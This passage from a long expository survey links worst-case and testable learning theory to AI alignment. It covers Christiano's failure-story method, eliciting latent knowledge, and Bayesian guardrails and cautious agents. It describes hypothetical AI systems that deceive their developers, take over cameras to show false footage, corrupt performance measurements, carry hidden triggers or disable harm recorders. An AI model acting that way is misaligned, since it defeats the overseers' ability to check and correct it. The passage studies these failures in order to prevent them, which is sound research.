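- for every distribution of labelled examples that the tester accepts with probability at least 1/4, the learner's error is at most opt + ε, with high probability.

Each condition is trivial to meet alone, since a tester that always accepts meets the first and one that always rejects meets the second. Repeating the test can bring the probabilities arbitrarily close to 1 and 0.

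The second condition requires only that the learner succeed on the accepted data, which need not be Gaussian. This matters because no finite sample can establish that data are Gaussian, or even close to it in the usual strict sense. Even checking that n-bit strings are uniformly random takes on the order of 2^(n/2) samples, or about 10¹⁵ for n = 100.

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's tester checks only the low-degree moments, which are averages of products of a few coordinates, such as x₁² or x₁·x₂. If these are close enough to their Gaussian values, then in every direction the points neither spread out too far nor bunch too tightly around any value. They proved that low-degree polynomials can then approximate every halfspace on these data, and the learner succeeds by fitting such a polynomial. The tester and learner together run in time n^Õ(1/ε⁴). Follow-up work lowered this to n^Õ(1/ε²), so the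 test adds almost nothing to the running time of learning halfspaces.

Checking the learner's error on fresh data cannot replace the test, because the same error rate can occur when the tester should reject and when it should accept. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the learned rule is wrong on 25% of new examples. Some halfspace may be nearly perfect, and the learner may have missed it because the data weren't Gaussian. The tester should then reject. Or the data may be Gaussian, with labels so corrupted that even the best halfspace is wrong on 24% of examples. The tester should then accept. If no labels are corrupted, checking the error is enough, because a good rule certainly exists and a high error means that the learner failed.

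Testing an assumption can make learning much slower. Learning a convex set, a region with no dents or holes, from Gaussian points takes time n^Õ(√n) for a fixed ε, but Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that any tester-learner pair for this task takes time 2^Ω(n).

The proof draws a long list of points from the Gaussian and generates the data by picking at random from this list. A tester that sees far fewer examples than the list contains can hardly tell them from Gaussian data, so it has to accept. In high dimensions, nearly every point on the list lies outside the convex hull of the others, so for almost any subset of the list there is a convex set that contains those points and no others from the list. The adversary chooses the subset by coin toss. Some convex set then labels every point correctly, but the learner can only guess the labels of points it hasn't seen.

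The idea has spread to other assumptions and problems. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026) calls such algorithms self-certifying and lists versions that test assumptions about label noise or count triangles in a graph. *Relatively Smart* (2026) connects testing to instance optimality. It replaces the tester with a certifier that outputs a number instead of yes or no, and uses learner-certifier pairs as the benchmark on each distribution separately.

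### When the data change after training

Testable learning assumes that future examples come from the same distribution as the training data. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, drop that assumption. Their learner gets labelled examples from the training distribution and unlabelled examples from the later one. They assume nothing about the later distribution. With high probability, the learner's error on the later distribution must be at most ε if it accepts, and it must accept if the two distributions are the same.

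For halfspaces and Gaussian training data with correct labels, there is an algorithm that runs in time d^O(log 1/ε), where d is the number of dimensions. One part of it can be illustrated in the plane, with a boundary through the origin. Suppose the training data fix the angle of the boundary to within 1° either way. The only points in doubt lie in two wedges, each 2° wide, which contain about 1.1% of the Gaussian training data. If about 1% of the new points lie there too, the learned rule is wrong on at most about 1% of them, and the learner can accept the new data. If 30% do, it should reject. When nearly all the training labels are the same, the boundary is too far out to locate, so the algorithm checks the moments of the new data to make sure that the new points also lie almost entirely on one side.

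The extra running time again depends on the problem. For convex sets, learning takes time 2^Õ(√d) when the distribution doesn't change, but any learner that meets Klivans and colleagues' conditions takes 2^Ω(d). They also showed that no algorithm, however long it runs, can guarantee an error better than order λ on the later data, where λ is now the smallest sum of training error and later error that any single rule in the class can achieve. If the correct labels change after training, λ is large, and unlabelled examples do not reveal the change.

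A learner can also reject individual inputs instead of the whole data set. In Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), *Beyond Perturbations*, the learner outputs a rule h and a set S of inputs on which it will answer, and it abstains on the rest. Let P be the training distribution, Q the later one and f the correct rule, which belongs to a known class and does not change. The learner must achieve, with high probability,

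The probability that x drawn from P falls outside S, plus the probability that x drawn from Q falls inside S and has h(x) ≠ f(x), is at most ε.

It rarely abstains on familiar inputs and rarely gives a wrong answer on any input. There can be no fixed limit on how often it abstains under Q, since Q may have nothing in common with P.

Their algorithm trains h in the usual way. It then searches the class for another rule that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees on many of the new ones. It abstains wherever the two rules differ, and repeats the search until no such rule is left. For example, suppose the correct rule labels the numbers in some interval positive, and the positive training examples lie between 2 and 5 and the negative ones below 1 or above 6. Intervals starting at 1.1 and at 2 fit the training data equally well, so if many new examples lie between those two numbers,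 the algorithm abstains on them.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this achieves ε of order √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, with n training examples and n new ones, where d is the VC dimension of the class. Without a change in distribution, the error is of order d/n. With d = 10 and a target of 1%, the number of training examples needed rises from about 1,000 to about 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that no learner can avoid this increase.

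The learner must see the new examples as a batch before it decides where to abstain. Otherwise an adversary who finds one input on which h is wrong can send it repeatedly. In a batch, the repeats form a cluster that the algorithm can detect. The guarantee holds even if the adversary knows h and picks the whole batch. In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on lower-case handwritten letters and tested it on a mixture that included capitals. A version of their method rejected mostly the capitals.

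Abstaining input by input takes more computation than rejecting a whole data set. According to Klivans and colleagues, abstaining this way is equivalent to a learning task that researchers believe takes more than polynomial time even for simple classes. Abstaining helps only if someone can handle the rejected inputs, as when an unsure agent asks a person for help.

### A claim that comes with a warning

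None of these learning theorists applies the idea to alignment, but the form of the guarantee carries over. The earlier claim was that training method T causes no catastrophe in any world w in a set S. With a test, it becomes:

- for every w, if the test accepts, then cost(T, w) = 0;
- for every w in S, the test accepts.

Under the earlier claim, developers could not tell if their world lay outside S. Here they get a rejection if it does, and can stop before they deploy the system. Mistakes in drawing up S also matter less, because the first line still covers any dangerous world that S leaves out.

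The difficulty now lies in proving that first line for every world, including those nobody has thought of. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan could do this for halfspaces because a few measurable averages determine whether their learner works. Nobody has a comparable theorem connecting a measurable property of a neural network to the absence of catastrophic behaviour.

A test of past behaviour also cannot detect a change that has not happened yet. Two AI systems might behave identically until a certain date, after which one turns against its developers. Their records from before that date are the same, so a test that uses only those records and accepts the safe system must also accept the other. If 10,000 checks find no failure, the developers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%, but only for inputs drawn the same way as those in the checks.

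A test can cover later behaviour if it has access to later inputs. A network with fixed weights can change its behaviour only in response to its input, and the methods of Klivans and of Goldwasser use samples of new inputs to find regions where the training data doesn't determine the correct output. But these methods guarantee only a small error rate, and a single hidden trigger among a million ordinary inputs barely changes that rate. If the system keeps learning after deployment, it no longer follows a fixed rule, and the theorems don't apply.

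In *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance*, Dallot, Emek and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem for forecasts. An algorithm that relies on an error rate estimated from a sample of its predictor's answers breaks down if the predictor's accuracy changes midway. They hedge instead, and require the guarantee to hold on every stretch of the input. For paging, their rule follows the predictor's advice with probability τ at each decision and otherwise ignores it. With a cache of 100 pages and τ = 0.5, the competitive ratio is at most 4 on any stretch where the advice is always good and about 21 where it is always bad, compared with about 10 for the same rule without advice. For cases in between, they assume that independent coin tosses determine when the advice is bad. If the predictor could time its failures, only the figure of 21 would apply.

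## Christiano's test: no plausible story of failure

No theorem yet lets a test certify that a neural network is safe. Paul Christiano, who came to AI alignment from theoretical computer science, proposes a standard that doesn't need one in *My research methodology* (2021). As in worst-case analysis, a training method must work in every case, but the cases are those people can imagine. He rejects a method as soon as anyone can tell a plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment, his term for an AI that strategically deceives its developers and resists correction.

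He also rejects a method if there is a plausible story in which it is uncompetitive, meaning that AI built this way would do much less, or cost much more, than AI built without the precautions. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, because an AI that never does anything deceives nobody and an AI built with no precautions is competitive.

### The unaligned benchmark

Christiano uses a particular unaligned AI as a benchmark for competitiveness. It gets input from cameras and acts through motors. Developers train one model to predict what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The AI then searches for plans whose predicted videos would get high ratings.

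In Christiano's failure story for this system, the predictive model is more accurate than the raters' own understanding of the world. Some plans acquire influence in ways that the model captures but the raters can't see. The AI could use that influence to take over the cameras and show false footage. The search picks such a plan because false footage can look better than any real future. Christiano adds details to test whether the story is coherent. For example, developers might ask the AI to design a computing cluster, and it might corrupt the measurements they use to estimate the cluster's performance.

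He thinks something like this will probably happen eventually, though it is far from certain. That is enough for him to reject the method, because he sees nothing in the story that contradicts what he knows about the world.

An obvious fix is to give the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they would miss. Christiano describes how this could fail too. Suppose the AI finds its model of the world by searching a vast number of candidates, a process too large for assistants to repeat or to check piece by piece. The model it selects makes valuable predictions about events off camera, such as what code a computer is running, so developers who refuse to use it fall behind the benchmark. But if they do use it, they have no way to read out the off-camera events, and the AI could again hack the cameras without their noticing.

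One commenter on Christiano's post put the whole procedure into logical form. In the notation used earlier for alignment claims, it is a search for a training method T such that

for every plausible world w, cost(T, w) = 0.

Programmers use the same kind of loop to generate software automatically. A tool proposes a program, a checker looks for an input on which it fails, and the tool then proposes a program that is correct on every failing input found so far. Each step is easier than the whole problem, since the tool handles a short list of cases and the checker handles a single program. The checker can sometimes prove that no failing input remains, whereas in Christiano's loop people do the checking and can report only that they can't think of another failure. He expects convincing arguments and some years in which people try and fail to find a plausible story of failure, rather than a literal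 proof of safety.

### A world made of atoms

Imitative generalization is Christiano's answer to the trouble with assistants. Developers normally let training search through models that no human can read. Here they search through descriptions of the world that a human can understand, perhaps with help, and look for a description z that maximizes

log P(z) + Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z).

P(z) is the probability a human assigns to z before seeing any data. P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability that a human relying on z assigns to the correct prediction yᵢ in case xᵢ, where yᵢ might be the next frame of a video. The hope is that a person who uses the winning z can predict the video and also work out whether someone has hacked the camera.

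Christiano left much of this open. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later discussion of the same idea, calls it an understatement to say that some details still needed work. He therefore aimed his failure story at the whole family of methods that fit the description:

- The AI learns a description of the world in terms of atoms, and predicts what people will do by simulating the atoms they consist of.
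- The video data sit as bits in a computer, which also consists of atoms. The AI learns a rule for reading those bits off the simulation, and learns nothing else about how atoms relate to everyday things.
- Any description that lets a human predict the video must include all the facts about atoms. Further statements, such as which atoms make up a person, lower the probability of the description and do nothing for its predictions.

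An invented example shows how much higher the wrong description can score. Suppose the atoms and the reading rule predict the video perfectly, and a human gives them a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Adding a correct dictionary between atoms and everyday objects might lower the prior by a further factor of 2⁵⁰. The dictionary can't improve a perfect fit, so the version without it scores about 10¹⁵ times higher and the search selects it. The human then has a description that predicts every frame but doesn't help her find out whether the frames are genuine.

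Given a failure story, a researcher can look for a flaw in the story or fix the algorithm. Christiano did the first and found the story inconsistent, because the computer running the simulation is part of the world it simulates and can't simulate its own atoms in full detail.

Christiano could repair the story, however. An AI that can't simulate every atom has to use shortcuts for some parts of the world, but those shortcuts may work at a lower level than human concepts do, or may be simple and alien. A dictionary that connects them to human concepts takes as many resources as before and still doesn't improve the predictions. He concluded that this version could probably happen, and went back to improving or replacing the algorithm.

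A commenter asked why the humans wouldn't simply notice that they couldn't answer the questions they cared about and have the AI search again. The scoring formula suggests a reply, though Christiano doesn't give one there. The humans can insist on a dictionary, but the data don't distinguish a correct dictionary from a wrong one that sounds right. If the humans refuse every description in unfamiliar terms, they probably lose to the benchmark.

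### What counts as plausible

"Worst case" here means the worst among worlds that don't contradict what the researcher knows, so even an unlikely story of failure counts. When every algorithm looks doomed, Christiano narrows this set of worlds. He looks through the failure stories for a feature he is willing to rule out, states its absence as an assumption, and discards the stories that violate it. His example is the strategy-stealing assumption, roughly that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence, people with aligned AI of similar strength could do as well.

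One reader wanted to go further and assume only that some disastrous error is very improbable, with simulations and experiments to support the estimate. Strategy stealing removes worlds from S, but this proposal keeps them and gives them a low probability, so the result would no longer be a claim about every case in S.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked in the comments how Christiano's standard compares with others, and offered five grades.

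| Grade | Developers are satisfied when |
|---|---|
| Naive alignment | they can tell a story about how the method works |
| Typical-case alignment | they have looked hard for failures, and failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome |
| Worst-case alignment | they have looked hard and can't think of a plausible failure |
| Ordinary paranoia | they can't think of any logically and physically possible failure |
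| Security mindset | they also have a written argument for safety, with concrete and very likely premises |

He expected many AI labs to stop at the naive grade and the better ones at typical-case alignment. Christiano's method belongs to the worst-case grade, but Kokotajlo pointed out that its grade depends on how strictly "plausible" is read. A loose reading turns the method into ordinary paranoia, and a strict one turns it into typical-case alignment.

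Christiano replied that worst-case alignment and ordinary paranoia lie on a spectrum and that no firm line between them is needed. As the work goes on, the most plausible remaining failure should become less plausible until it is obviously absurd. He saw the security-mindset standard as a later stopping point in the same process, and expected experiments to replace much of the theory before anyone reached it.

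Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, liked the loop but asked when a story of failure is compelling enough to abandon an algorithm. People had raised early doubts about AI assistants, such as whether people who each know only one language could use them to translate, but Christiano had kept working on the method for years. Christiano answered that he sets a low bar, treating a story as plausible until someone shows it to be implausible. By that standard he could always have told a story in which the assistants failed, but he had hoped to fix the method without many big changes.

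Shah then argued that the low bar would defeat every proposal. Developers can never fully control what patterns of thought an AI learns, or how those patterns will work in new circumstances. For any method, one can say that its designers overlooked some circumstance, that the AI learned a rule that works everywhere else, and that the circumstance then arose.

Christiano begins a story from that circumstance. He asks what rule the AI learned and why it leads to disaster there, then adds details until the story either proves implausible or seems sound. A good way to show that a story is implausible is to find another model that fits the training data better or is easier to learn, since training would then have produced that model instead. He can't specify a billion parameters this way, so he accepts a story if it still seems sound after a limited number of details. He agreed that this takes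 discretion. Shah said he could not yet reproduce Christiano's intuitions, but meant this as a remark about himself, not about the method's worth.

Membership of S therefore depends partly on one researcher's trained judgment, and, unlike in paging, there are no records to check that judgment against. Some proposals for cautious agents define the plausible set formally, by the weight an agent gives each hypothesis, but Christiano's test does not. Because his bar for plausibility is low, the test is more likely to discard a good method than to pass a dangerous one. Discarding a good method is the safer mistake, but the test may reject every method.

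A reader named Ofer proposed a failure story that could apply to every competitive scheme that uses AI helpers. Perhaps any helper capable enough to help make or check safe AI is also too complex for people to rule out egregious misalignment, unless they already have another helper they trust. Ofer compared this with evolution from the first mammal to humans, where perhaps no animal along the way was both useful enough and simple enough. Christiano counts an argument like this as a kind of success if it holds up. When he runs out of algorithms to try, he tries to combine his failure stories into one account of why alignment might be impossible, which could show what extra facts about the world a working method would need.

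Many people objected that no one would ever train the networks in these stories, since real networks don't simulate atoms or derive theorems from a list of axioms. Christiano accepts this but thinks that powerful models will contain steps resembling such simple cognition, and he doubts that a technique that fails on simple cognition will work on a messier kind. He had seen no alignment scheme that relied on complexity to work. A bigger model is more likely to have some part that people can easily understand, even though they are less likely to understand every part.

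This is a fair reason to start with simple cases, but it gives less reason to think that passing them is enough. Christiano concedes that a method might work for simple cognition and fail for complex cognition, so he would then move on to the complex cases. The planted clique problem shows why this is necessary, because some algorithms that worked on the plain random graph failed once an adversary deleted competing edges.

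### Graphs, worlds and secrets

Christiano raises the objection that theorists work differently. Their worst case is a particular graph on which an algorithm runs slowly, and they can list every vertex and edge. Nobody can specify a world that completely, because too much happens in it. He admits that theorists therefore have a better-grounded sense of what counts as a hard case.

He considers this mostly a difference of degree. Theorists also begin with vague cases, such as a graph with two dense clusters and two edges between them, and they rarely write out the whole graph to work out what an algorithm will do. An alignment researcher can also make the important parts of a story exact. If the AI in the story reasons by logical deduction, the researcher can specify its formal language and proof search order, then show how it goes wrong in a toy setting.

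Christiano compares this to early cryptography. Cryptographers started by telling stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and only gradually arrived at definitions such as semantic security. Roughly, semantic security requires that an eavesdropper can efficiently work out nothing about a message from the encrypted text that she couldn't have worked out without it. Christiano concedes that most of theoretical computer science gets past the storytelling stage quickly, and that alignment had not.

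Wei Dai, another commenter, drew the opposite lesson from cryptography, which had made him much more pessimistic about alignment. Christiano replied that when a real system with a security proof turns out to be weak, a theorist could usually have named the attack the proof didn't cover beforehand, and people hadn't cared enough to deal with it. He guessed that this was also true of SSH, a widely used protocol for logging in to remote computers. He also doubted that the comparison with cryptography carries over well, because alignment seems to be more about not creating an opponent than about withstanding one.

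Even if he is right about SSH, a security proof covers only the attacks in its model, and failures come from attacks outside it. Christiano accounts for this by planning further checks on any algorithm that passes his test. Before using it where failure would be catastrophic, he would want to prove whatever properties can be proved and test it on inputs designed to make it fail. He would also change the training procedure in ways that seem as bad as possible while his arguments for safety still apply, and test the results. This last check is meant to find errors near the edge of S, where misjudged cases are most likely.

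### The odds in 2021 and what came next

In 2021 Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible story of failure. Many people thought this was much too high. He argued that problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often end in either a solution or a clear picture of why there is none. He also thought there was about an even chance that no big theoretical insight was coming, so he wanted practical work to continue in parallel.

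Christiano was optimistic partly because his target was narrow. He wanted to rule out only failures that differ so clearly from what developers want that one could hope to prevent them in every case, and he thought there were few of these. Commenters objected that deception is the default result of optimizing hard for almost anything. Christiano answered that insecure software is also the default, yet a well-written program for unpacking compressed files should never let a malicious file record the user's keystrokes. His reply shows that a default can be avoidable, but not that anyone knows how to avoid deception, and one of the objectors stressed that nobody could yet write the code to do so.

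Christiano's group, the Alignment Research Center, next studied the difficulty from the atoms story in isolation. In a late 2021 report, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called it eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. They presented the work as a game between a Builder, who proposes training methods, and a Breaker, who looks for counterexamples. One recurring counterexample is an AI that learns to answer as a human observer would, instead of saying what it knows. It gives the same answers as an AI that reports what it knows whenever the human is right, so training on those cases can't distinguish the two.

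Abram Demski, in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, reads the report's rules as allowing any counterexample, however improbable. He describes a variant in which Builder argues only that a method probably works and must state every assumption about what is unlikely. Breaker can then reply that one improbable counterexample suggests many more of the same kind, which together are too probable to ignore. Shlegeris makes a related point in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*. He doesn't think it very likely that a terrorist will join the team that labels an AI's training data and poison the data, but he guesses there are 100 other scenarios about as plausible. If each independently had a 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 39%.

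A commenter on Demski's essay objected that the game leads researchers to assume one speculative danger after another until they are searching only a tiny, contorted part of the space of solutions. Suppose developers train an AI to imitate people and then reward it for approaching diamonds. Breaker says that the AI might come to care about the reward process instead, and Builder gives up on plain rewards. The commenter would rather find out, partly by experiment, which training settings make an AI care about the reward process. Demski replied that Builder is free to make that kind of argument. The rules do allow it, but a player who treats each counterexample as decisive will seldom make it, and Christiano's low bar for stories of failure encourages players to treat counterexamples that way.

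Eliciting latent knowledge remains difficult. In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) still listed it among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise, and chose more measurable problems for its work on automating alignment research. The Alignment Research Center's later conjectures on explaining neural networks replace judging whether a story of failure is plausible with a formal target, matching sampling.

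### Whether a bad option exists, and how common it is

Christiano's phrase "for every plausible world" covers both what the AI turns out to be and what it then does. Shlegeris argues that the two need different treatment, and says he had confused them himself until shortly before writing.

Suppose ten clever people inspect the plans of a misaligned AI for hidden dangers. The AI is looking for a dangerous plan they will miss, and even one is enough. If 1,000 plans would get past the inspectors and better inspection blocks 999 of them, the AI can use the last one. But the training process that produced the AI does not seek out dangerous models. If 1,000 out of every million models that training might reach are dangerous, and developers eliminate 999 of them, the risk falls by a factor of about 1,000. Shlegeris writes that if half of the reachable models were aligned, the chance of survival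 would be one half.

The two cases call for different answers to someone who says a danger is far-fetched. When an opponent chooses the action, a strange action remains likely because the opponent selects for it, so the critic has to show that no bad action exists or that the opponent couldn't find one. When the danger comes from training, the two sides should argue about the distribution of trained models. Shlegeris gives another answer for people who assume the worst as a problem-solving method. A cryptographer who assumes an eavesdropper on every line knows that most lines have none. A method that works under that assumption will also work under milder ones, and if no method does, the cryptographer learns that someone must secure the lines by other means.

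Shlegeris writes no formula, but his distinction amounts to a claim with two quantifiers:

the probability, over models m that T produces, that some situation x makes m behave catastrophically is at most δ.

The model m is drawn at random, and then an opponent who has seen m picks the situation x. The semi-random clique problem has the same order, with the adversary editing the graph after the random choices are made. The opponent may be a person who knows a trigger phrase or the AI itself, so the claim has to hold for every x. It is enough for the probability of drawing an m that fails to be small.

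In practice, Christiano's test is closer to beyond-worst-case analysis than its wording suggests. He can reject a story of failure by showing that training would more readily find some other model, so a method doesn't fail just because a dangerous model exists. But he doesn't estimate how likely training is to find the dangerous model, and a story in which that chance is 1% would probably count as plausible.

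Training is also no longer a neutral process once people select among its results. Suppose that 1% of trained models are deceptive and pass every safety check, while 90% of the honest ones fail some check. If developers keep retraining until a model passes, about 9% of the models they deploy will be deceptive, because the checks removed most of the honest ones. An attacker who poisons the training data interferes more directly, so developers need a guarantee that holds for every choice the attacker could make.

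To estimate δ, people would also have to be able to recognise a bad model. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the public version of an internal Anthropic document, says that people could still understand what models at the time were doing by reviewing it directly, but that direct review can't be relied on for systems smarter than their overseers. For those systems, a count of dangerous models based on inspection would be too low by an unknown amount.

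## Agents that guard against every plausible hypothesis

Christiano's test relies on people to judge which stories of failure are plausible. A Bayesian agent can calculate plausibility instead. It starts with a list of hypotheses about the world and a prior probability for each. As data arrive, it raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the data well and lowers the rest. The updated probability is called the *posterior* probability. The designer can then count a hypothesis as plausible if its posterior is high enough.

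Suppose an agent is considering an action, and three hypotheses remain.

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.9 |

Weighting each hypothesis by its posterior gives an average chance of harm of 0.0117, of which C contributes about three quarters. The highest chance among hypotheses with a posterior above 5% is 0.02. Lowering the cutoff to 2% doesn't change this maximum, but lowering it to just below 1% includes C and raises it to 0.9, the highest among all three hypotheses.

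Using a cutoff can also be less cautious than averaging over all hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis has a posterior of 90% and predicts no harm, while 100 others have 0.1% each and predict certain harm. A cutoff of 1% excludes those 100, so the worst plausible chance of harm is 0, but the average is 10%. This is another form of Shlegeris's point about many far-fetched scenarios.

### The pessimistic agent

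Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that assumes the worst among its likely hypotheses. It tries to collect rewards, which are numbers between 0 and 1. At each step it ranks its hypotheses by posterior and takes them from the top until together they hold more than a fraction β of the probability. With β = 0.95, it would keep A and B in the example. With β = 0.99 it would also keep C, because A and B hold exactly 0.99 and the rule requires more. The agent then picks the policy π, or way of acting, that maximizes

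min over ν in the selected set of V(π, ν),

where V(π, ν) is the expected future reward of policy π if hypothesis ν is true, with later rewards counting for less.

An agent like this avoids trying anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step the agent draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor at random from its posteriors, and calculates the reward that mentor would get in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also chooses if the agent's worst-case value is 0, meaning that under some plausible hypothesis every option might earn nothing.

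Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's and the probability of asking the mentor falls to 0. Both proofs assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the agent's hypotheses, and that real rewards stay above some fixed positive amount. Neither result gives a rate, so convergence could take a very long time.

Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has not happened yet. E must be something that a program could recognise from the agent's history within certain limits on time and memory, and the agent's hypotheses must include every world that a program could simulate within slightly looser limits. The theorem then bounds the probability that an action the agent chose itself is ever the first to cause E:

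probability ≤ (1 − β) / w_E.

Here w_E is the prior probability of the hypothesis that the world is exactly like the real one until E happens, after which every reward is 0.

The proof works because no data can distinguish this gloomy hypothesis from the truth until E happens, so the ratio between their posteriors stays fixed. The posterior of the truth is also unlikely ever to fall far below its prior, as the next section explains. If β is close enough to 1, the gloomy hypothesis therefore always stays in the selected set, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent picks another action or, if every available action has that value, asks the mentor.

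The designers don't have to describe E, which matters because nobody can list every catastrophe in advance. But β may have to be very close to 1. If w_E is one in a million and the designers want the probability to be at most 1%, then 1 − β can be at most 10⁻⁸, so the agent may ignore only one hundred-millionth of its posterior.

A period in which the mentor makes every decision would help, because the data would raise the posterior of the truth before the agent starts to act. But the data can't change the ratio of the gloomy hypothesis's posterior to the truth's. If the prior halves with each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis, and a program that recognises E takes 100 bits, that ratio is roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Even if the agent had almost identified the true world, it could then ignore only about 10⁻³² of its posterior.

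A mentor that would avoid catastrophe when acting alone may still cause one in a situation the agent has helped create. In an example of Cohen and Hutter's, the mentor chooses between two actions, heads and tails, by tossing a fair coin. Heads earns 1 and tails earns 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it learns to choose heads more than half the time, so an observer who compares a fair coin with a slightly biased one eventually becomes 99% certain of the bias. This would rarely happen with the mentor alone. For β close enough to 1, the safety theorem implies that the agent is unlikely to take the action that finally convinces the observer. The mentor usually takes it, after the agent's earlier choices have made the observer nearly certain.

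### Bounds on the chance of harm

A guardrail is a separate check that blocks dangerous actions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues ask how such a check can bound the chance of harm under the true hypothesis when that hypothesis is unknown.

If the observations are independent draws from the same distribution, the posterior of the true hypothesis tends to 1. The guardrail can then choose the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and chance of harm, and use that hypothesis's chance of harm as its estimate. After enough data, this estimate is at least the true chance of harm, because the true hypothesis then has the highest posterior and any other hypothesis with a larger product must predict more harm. In the example, the products for A, B and C are 0.0009, 0.0018 and 0.009, so the estimate is 0.9. It falls to 0.02 only once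 C's posterior drops below about 0.2%. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data required.

An agent's observations are not independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use a bound on the posterior of the true hypothesis. If its prior is p, then for any δ, the probability that its posterior ever falls below δ·p is at most δ. The bound holds because, when the true hypothesis generates the data, the expected value of 1/posterior never increases over time. Markov's inequality then limits the probability that 1/posterior is large at any one time, and a stronger version, Ville's inequality, limits the probability that it is ever large.

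Their guardrail goes down the hypotheses in order of posterior. It keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the total so far, counting itself. If α < δ·p, then with probability at least 1 − δ the truth stays in this set at every step, and

true chance of harm ≤ the highest chance of harm in the set.

In the example, B has about 9% of the combined probability of A and B, and C has 1% of the combined probability of all three. With α = 5%, the set contains A and B, and the bound is 0.02. But if the true hypothesis has a prior of 10% and the operator wants 95% confidence, α must be below 0.5%. C then enters the set, and the bound rises to 0.9.

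They tested these rules on a small game in which an agent picks one of ten options per turn, for up to 25 turns. The average reward of each option depends on ten hidden yes-or-no values, so there are 1,024 hypotheses, all equally likely at the start. A reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the game, so the options with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. The guardrail blocks any option whose estimated chance of causing an explosion is above a limit.

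Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with a very small α blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died and earned little. With α near 1, the agent died often. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the plain posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Even a guardrail that knew the true hypothesis allowed many deaths when its limit was 0.1, because a 10% risk of death on each turn adds up to a 93% risk over 25 turns.

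For 95% confidence in this game, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. The theorem guarantees nothing once α reaches 1/1,024. In practice the guardrail overestimated the danger far more often than the theorem requires, but mostly for the safer options. For options with a true 50% chance of an explosion, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger.

A separate problem is how harm enters the data. One hypothesis is that the record reliably shows harm when it occurs. A rival is that "harm" just means whatever the record shows. While the recording works, the two predict the same data, so their relative probability doesn't change. If someone disables the recorder, the data favour the rival. For example, if the first hypothesis gave each of three incidents a 90% chance of appearing in the record and none did, its odds against the rival fall by a factor of 1,000. Bengio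 and colleagues propose that the guardrail treat tampering as a harm, so that it can block the first attempt while both hypotheses are still plausible.

### Replacing the cutoff

Two papers from 2026 return to the posterior average. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) make an agent cautious by giving it a prior that allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent used to good rewards then has little to gain and a lot to lose by trying something new. It maximizes expected reward, and a mentor takes over whenever the best expected value it can find is −1 or less.

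In the three-hypothesis example, suppose harm means receiving −L forever and any other outcome earns 1. The average chance of harm is 0.0117, so the mentor takes over once L reaches about 170. Every hypothesis contributes to this average, however small its posterior, so small dangers add up.

Ebtekar and Cohen's prior covers every world that a program can simulate, including worlds that work normally until some event and then pay −L forever. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E. They prove that if

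L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on E, then the optimizing part of the agent is never the first to cause E. The bound doesn't involve the prior of the true world, unlike Cohen and Hutter's, and has no failure probability.

They also prove that, over T steps, the number of steps on which the agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor grows at most slightly faster than T^(2/3). For T = 1,000,000 that is about 10,000 steps, or 1%, ignoring constants. But the constants grow as L². For an event that takes 100 bits to recognise, L must be at least 10³⁰, and the performance bound is then uninformative until about 10¹⁸⁰ steps. The agent may do much better than its bound, but nobody has proved that it will.

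*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes the other design. It trains a network, the Predictor, to approximate posterior probabilities for statements about the world, without rewarding it for the effects of its answers. A guardrail uses the Predictor to compare the chance of harm from releasing an answer with the chance from withholding it. If withholding had a 0.001 chance of harm in the example, the average of 0.0117 would make the odds of harm about 12 times as high for releasing, and the guardrail would block the answer if its limit were below that ratio.

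Their theorem concerns the danger that training produces a Predictor that hides harm. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous networks among random networks that do equally well on the training objective, and let B be the most by which training can increase such a fraction. Then

probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ B · R.

If R were one in a million and B were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. This resembles the claim drawn from Shlegeris's distinction, in which the model is chosen by chance, but here no opponent then picks the situation, and the bound does not cover adversarial queries. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would need many coordinated errors, and that B is small because nothing in training rewards those errors. They have measured neither, and the paper gives requirements for the system but not a finished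 design.

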